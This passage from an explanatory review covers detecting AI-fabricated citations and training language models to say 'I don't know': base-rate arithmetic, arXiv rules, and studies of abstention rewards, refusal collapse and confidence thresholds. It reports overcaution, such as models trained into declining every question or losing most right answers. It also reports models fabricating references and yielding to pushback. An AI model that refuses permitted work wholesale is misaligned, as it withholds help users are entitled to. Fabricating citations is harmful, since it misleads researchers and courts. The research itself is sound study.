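| The case name and the reference do not match | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
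| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often lack the official page breaks, so a better model wouldn't solve the problem. The Princeton team wants courts to make all opinions freely available, which would help people who represent themselves as well as software. They also suggest screening documents at or before filing. The agent found more than ten typing errors that the lawyers had missed, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

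Planted errors may be easier to spot than the subtle overstatements in real briefs. The article also reports what share of bad citations the agent caught but not how often it flagged good ones, and a court would need both figures.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If a share $r$ of the references is fabricated, the chance that a flagged reference really is fabricated is

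$$\frac{0.95\,r}{0.95\,r + 0.01\,(1-r)}$$

For 10,000 references, this gives:

| Share fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Real but flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 29 | about 100 | 22% |
| 3% | 285 | 97 | 75% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |

The fabrication rate in the first row is close to that in published papers, and the rate in the last row is typical of a model writing references from memory. The checker is equally good in both cases. If 0.3% of references are fabricated, 90% of its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 3 in 10,000 real references.

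The rate of fabricated references can be much lower, as in Topaz and colleagues' audit, which found only about one in 24,000. On the audited references, the same checker would flag about 3,800 fabricated ones and 970,000 real ones, so only about one flag in 250 would be correct. Audits of published work therefore need several rounds of filtering.

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, 96% of the references flagged by both would be fabricated, even if only 0.3% of all references were. In practice, an obscure regional journal missing from one database is likely to be missing from the next, so both checkers may wrongly flag real articles from it.

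Checking a model's raw output is also easier because the software can read the reference directly instead of extracting it from a PDF. If the model used search, the software can test whether a cited link is among the pages the model fetched, which is how Hirsch and colleagues removed fabricated links. A false alarm about a draft also does less harm, since it leads to one more search or one lost reference, while a false alarm about a published paper can lead to an accusation of misconduct.

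### What arXiv and journals require

arXiv's rule demands strong evidence, which suits a setting where most automatic flags would be wrong. Since May 2026, the preprint server has threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. CERN Courier (2026) quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as setting the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers.

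Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said in a series of posts that every author is responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it, Research Information reported. After an author's arXiv ban ends, they must get a paper accepted elsewhere before arXiv will take it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

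Journals have no single rule of this kind. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which hold human authors responsible for any material they produced with AI. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to go further by running automatic reference checks before peer review and screening papers already in print, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found that review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

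Some publishers already screen submissions, where the checker's flags are probably more likely to be right than in published papers. Grounded AI's chief executive estimates that submissions contain ten times as many problem references as published papers. If so, the rate of problem references in submissions would be around 3%, and about three quarters of the checker's flags would be right. Authors could also still correct or explain a flagged reference before anyone else cites it.

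## Training models to decline

A developer can teach a model to say "I don't know" by choosing what each kind of reply earns during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and an abstention earns $r$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ points on average. Answering pays when this is more than $r$, which rearranges to

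$$p > \frac{r+c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and an abstention earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If an abstention earns 0.3 points, the threshold rises to 65%.

The formula describes the best policy for a model that can estimate its own chances. Training often ends up somewhere else.

### From relabelled answers to rewards

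Early methods changed the answers that models were trained to give, without changing the reward. In R-Tuning (2024), the developer asks the model a set of training questions, replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and trains the model on the revised answers. The new answers reflect what the model knew when it was tested, so they become outdated as training changes what it knows.

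Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model writes its own replies, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) tried this on two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, with about 8,000 training questions. They always deducted 1 point for a wrong answer and varied the reward for abstaining. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers on four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

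| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, option to decline | none | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining was never better than guessing, and both models stopped doing it. Both abstained more often as the reward rose.

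Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. This is less convincing when the trained models are compared with the first row, where untrained models were given the option to decline. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred than in the first row, but also 17 fewer right ones. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. With a reward of 0, it gave about 10 fewer right answers per hundred and hardly any fewer wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a gap of ten points may be due to chance.

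Before training, the Granite model almost never wrote "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised its share of right answers from 46% to 66%, but it still never declined. Jha and colleagues then trained another copy, first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, and then with reinforcement learning. That copy got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 39%. Its share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower than the first copy's, and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower.

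### Adjusting the reward to the question

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make abstention depend more on how hard a question is. They built on GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several replies to each question, here eight. Software scores each reply, subtracts the group's average score from it and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Training then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely.

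A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Each score is then normalized by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. TIAR adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the normalized score of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers that were right. If one of eight replies is right, three are wrong and four are abstentions, the average is −0.25 and each abstention's normalized score is 0.38. Since $\hat{p}$ is 0.25, TIAR adds 0.5 and raises it to 0.88. With three right answers and one wrong one, TIAR would instead lower it from −0.38 to −0.88. The adjustment therefore strengthens the existing incentive to abstain or to answer, and abstaining is still favored only when fewer than 50% of attempted answers are right.

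Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 factual questions and tested the models on *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 sets of questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much medicine to give it.

The gains were small. For Llama, TIAR beat the same training without the adjustment on 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. According to the paper's summary, TIAR achieved the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the detailed results don't support this. TIAR had the best score outright in one category with Llama and two with Qwen, and it tied for best in one category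 with each model. Each result comes from a single training run.

### How a model learns to refuse everything

Granite's 100% abstention rate is an example of a more general problem. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how a sensible reward can produce a model that declines every question.

In a hypothetical training set, half the questions are easy for the model (95% right) and half are hard (5% right). A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 4.5, and an abstention earns nothing, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 82%. It would earn the most by answering the easy half and declining the hard half, for an average of about 0.36 points per question. But the model starts by answering everything and loses an average of 1.75 points per question, because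 its mistakes on the hard half outweigh its gains on the easy half.

Training responds by making answers less likely. The same weights handle all the questions, so the tendency to answer falls for the easy ones too. For a single question, the push on this tendency, $v$, is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,g - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability of answering and $g$ is the average gain from answering. The second term is the anchor, a penalty that developers add to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Here $v_0$ is the original tendency and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. The factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward for answering easy questions and the pull back towards the original model therefore fade together.

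If the model answers one time in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight sampled replies contain only abstentions. Every reply in such a group earns 0, so none scores above the group's average and the model learns nothing from the question. Meanwhile, the average score has risen from −1.75 to almost 0, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

GRPO adds another problem because it divides scores by their spread within each group. When only one response in a group gives an answer and the rest decline, that answer scores about 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty was. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%.

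Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using trivia questions and a different training method that doesn't divide by the spread. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but its average probability of answering reached only 0.65.

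The collapse can happen only if answering every question scores worse than declining every question. Jha and colleagues' results fit that condition well. Granite got 47% of the medical questions right when it had to answer. The two settings in which it declined most or all of them had thresholds of 50% and 65%, both above its accuracy. Qwen got 67.5% right, above every threshold, and never collapsed.

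The repair is to take the option to decline out of training. The model answers every question, and the system also reports a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha y + 1 - (y-s)^2$$

The last part is a Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. After training, the developer picks a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it.

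The extra reward for being right, $\alpha$, has to be above 1. Without this reward, a model could score higher by giving wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 points on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% scores 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the first scores 1.39 on average and the second still scores 1.

On the same mixture of questions, this training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions it answered from 47% to about 80%. The evidence is limited because the mixtures were designed to trigger the collapse and both models belong to one family. The experiment also used a small add-on to read confidence from the model's internal activations, so it doesn't show that the repair works for confidence a model states in words.

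### Applying a threshold afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, also leave confidence out of the model's training. Their method, TAPS, trains the model only to answer correctly, giving it 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A separate program then estimates the confidence in each answer and withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold.

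To compare this fairly with abstention training, they set the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions. Otherwise a model could look more reliable just by answering fewer questions. For example, one model might answer 5 questions out of 100 and get all 5 right, while another answers 80 and gets 72 right. The first may be no better at judging its answers, because the second might also be right on the 5 answers it is most confident in.

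They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without search. The table shows the share of given answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. In each row, all three systems answer the same share of questions. TruthRL is trained with the plain rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and UCPO adjusts its rewards during training.

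| Abstention training | Abstention-trained model | Original model with threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Putting a threshold on the original model beat two of the three methods. TruthRL did better than the threshold, mostly by giving more right answers, which training for accuracy also achieves. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and a threshold based on semantic entropy did equally well at choosing which questions to decline.

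TAPS is slightly more accurate than the best abstention training. Its error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than that of three versions of TruthRL, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole lead came from Qwen3 8B, on which TAPS was better by about 5 points. On the other two models, it was worse by 0.3 points on average.

The two methods differ much more in how much control they give the developer. A developer using TAPS can change the threshold at any time, even for a single user. To make an abstention-trained model more willing to answer, the developer has to retrain it, which may not work. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should move the threshold from 25% to 50% to 75%. In eight of nine cases, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, a similar range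 of rewards took Granite from never declining to always declining, so the reward can also have far too much effect.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) aims to let users make the same model more or less cautious by changing the prompt. During training, a sentence in the prompt states how much an abstention is worth, with values from 0.2 to 0.8. Moon's small models mostly ignored a stated threshold, but they had no training of this kind.

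A model trained to abstain needs no extra software once it is in use, whereas TAPS needs a confidence estimate for every answer. The best estimator overall was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It takes little compute to run, but the developer has to fit it on answers labelled right or wrong, and fit it again after further training. Semantic entropy needs no access to the model's internals but requires several answers to each question. Training for accuracy can also weaken confidence estimates. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made several of them noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not the refitted probe.

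### A threshold with a guarantee

A developer still has to decide where to put the threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use data to choose a threshold that limits the rate of wrong answers. The model answers each question several times, and an answer's score is the number of other answers that agree with it. The system gives the highest-scoring answer, or abstains if that score is below the threshold.

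To set the threshold, the developer needs $n$ questions with known answers. If the acceptable rate of wrong answers is $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the $\alpha$ in the repair above), the rule is to use the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer on a new question is then at most 5%. This holds for any model and any score, however badly calibrated, though a poor score makes the system decline more often.

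The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over questions and over possible calibration sets, so it gives little information about any particular question.

The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Roughly, the questions must come from the same source, and the system must handle them in the same way. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), a newer version of the method, relies on the same assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that a developer can break this assumption by changing the settings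 used to run the model, even if the questions stay the same.

Pressure can also break such a guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) studied a related guarantee, that a set of candidate answers will contain the right answer 90% of the time. When four small open models saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer, the rate fell to 74%. The questions were the same, but the models had become less confident in the right answers.

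A user's objection could similarly undermine conformal abstention. If a persuasive message leads the model to give the same wrong answer in all ten samples, that answer gets the highest possible score and passes any threshold. A very long document could have the same effect if the model takes the rent from the wrong lease every time. A threshold set on short, unchallenged questions carries no guarantee in either case.

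The developer could include such cases in the calibration set, but the guarantee would still apply only to the average error rate. Suppose a tenth of the questions involve pushback, and the system gives wrong answers to 30% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% limit despite the much higher rate under pushback.

### What ordinary reasoning training does

Most reinforcement learning is meant to improve reasoning, but it can make a model less willing to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions were better at solving problems but abstained on 24% fewer unanswerable questions on average. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or reduced it.

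The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. This resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the models did not fully use the information in the circuit.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, observed the change directly by training four small models on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. All the training problems had answers, so declining never earned a reward.

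Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs, and rewarded the model for declining those. The refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school problems and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

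The trained models also declined unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the rate of declining rose from 9% to 99%, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions they tested were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline everything except mathematics problems would also score 99%, so testing their interpretation requires a control with answerable factual questions.

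More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They also generated at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

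The leading commercial models are harder to test this way because outsiders can't get the same model without its reasoning training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports limited abstention in frontier models on questions that combine text and images. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, declined often on SimpleQA, and GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned first. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to weaken abstention. The effect probably depends on whether the training includes questions for which declining earns more reward than guessing.

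### The cost of declining too often

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, show how many fewer questions a model can answer correctly after abstention training. They trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Pararel dataset and tested it on Pararel and three other datasets. The table gives the share of all questions the model answered correctly.

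| Questions | Before training | R-Tuning | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning made the model lose more than three quarters of its right answers on the science questions. The model had learned when to decline one kind of question, and it declined other kinds far too often.

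FISCORE, An and Xu's own method, lost much less. The model gives ten answers to each training question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention. Software groups the answers by meaning, then rewards "sure" labels on answers in groups of at least five and "unsure" labels on the rest. The method also needs a separate reward for right answers. Without it, the model labelled almost everything "unsure", because it could get the full reward by giving many different wrong answers and labelling them all "unsure". Che and colleagues' repair needs its extra reward for a similar reason.

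The harm done by declining also depends on what the user can do next. A researcher who gets "I don't know" instead of a reference can search a catalogue in a few minutes. A patient with an urgent question and nobody else to ask may be harmed more. The threshold for declining should therefore vary with the use, which favours methods that let a developer change it without retraining.

### Pushback, false premises and long inputs

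Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, neutral questions. Jha and colleagues used exam and mathematics problems, while An and Xu, Che and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions. None of these experiments included a user who disputed an answer, demanded a fixed number of references or supplied a document of hundreds of pages.

The main exception is false premises, which *AbstentionBench* includes. After TIAR training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 46.7% of the false-premise questions, the same share as after training without the adjustment. Qwen3 8B declined 89.5% with the adjustment and 87.7% without it. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.2 declined 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 56% and the TIAR-trained Llama declined 52%. Judging by the percentages, that comparison used only 27 questions, so the differences mean little.

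A simpler remedy, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), also helped on this benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one describing situations in which the model should not answer, and it raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unwarranted refusals.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to single questions and plan to study longer conversations. Abstention training might make a model say "I don't know" whenever a user objects, even after a right answer. A test would have to count those cases separately from switches to a wrong answer. The training might also make models decline more answerable questions in long inputs, since the models in Eliav's test already declined many near their length limits.

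None of the training experiments included requests for references either. A model can decline part of such a request, unlike a trivia question, for instance by giving three references when the user wanted five. Developers could score each reference separately during training, with 1 point for a real work, −3 for an invented one and 0 for one left out. The model should then include a reference only if it is more than 75% likely to be real.
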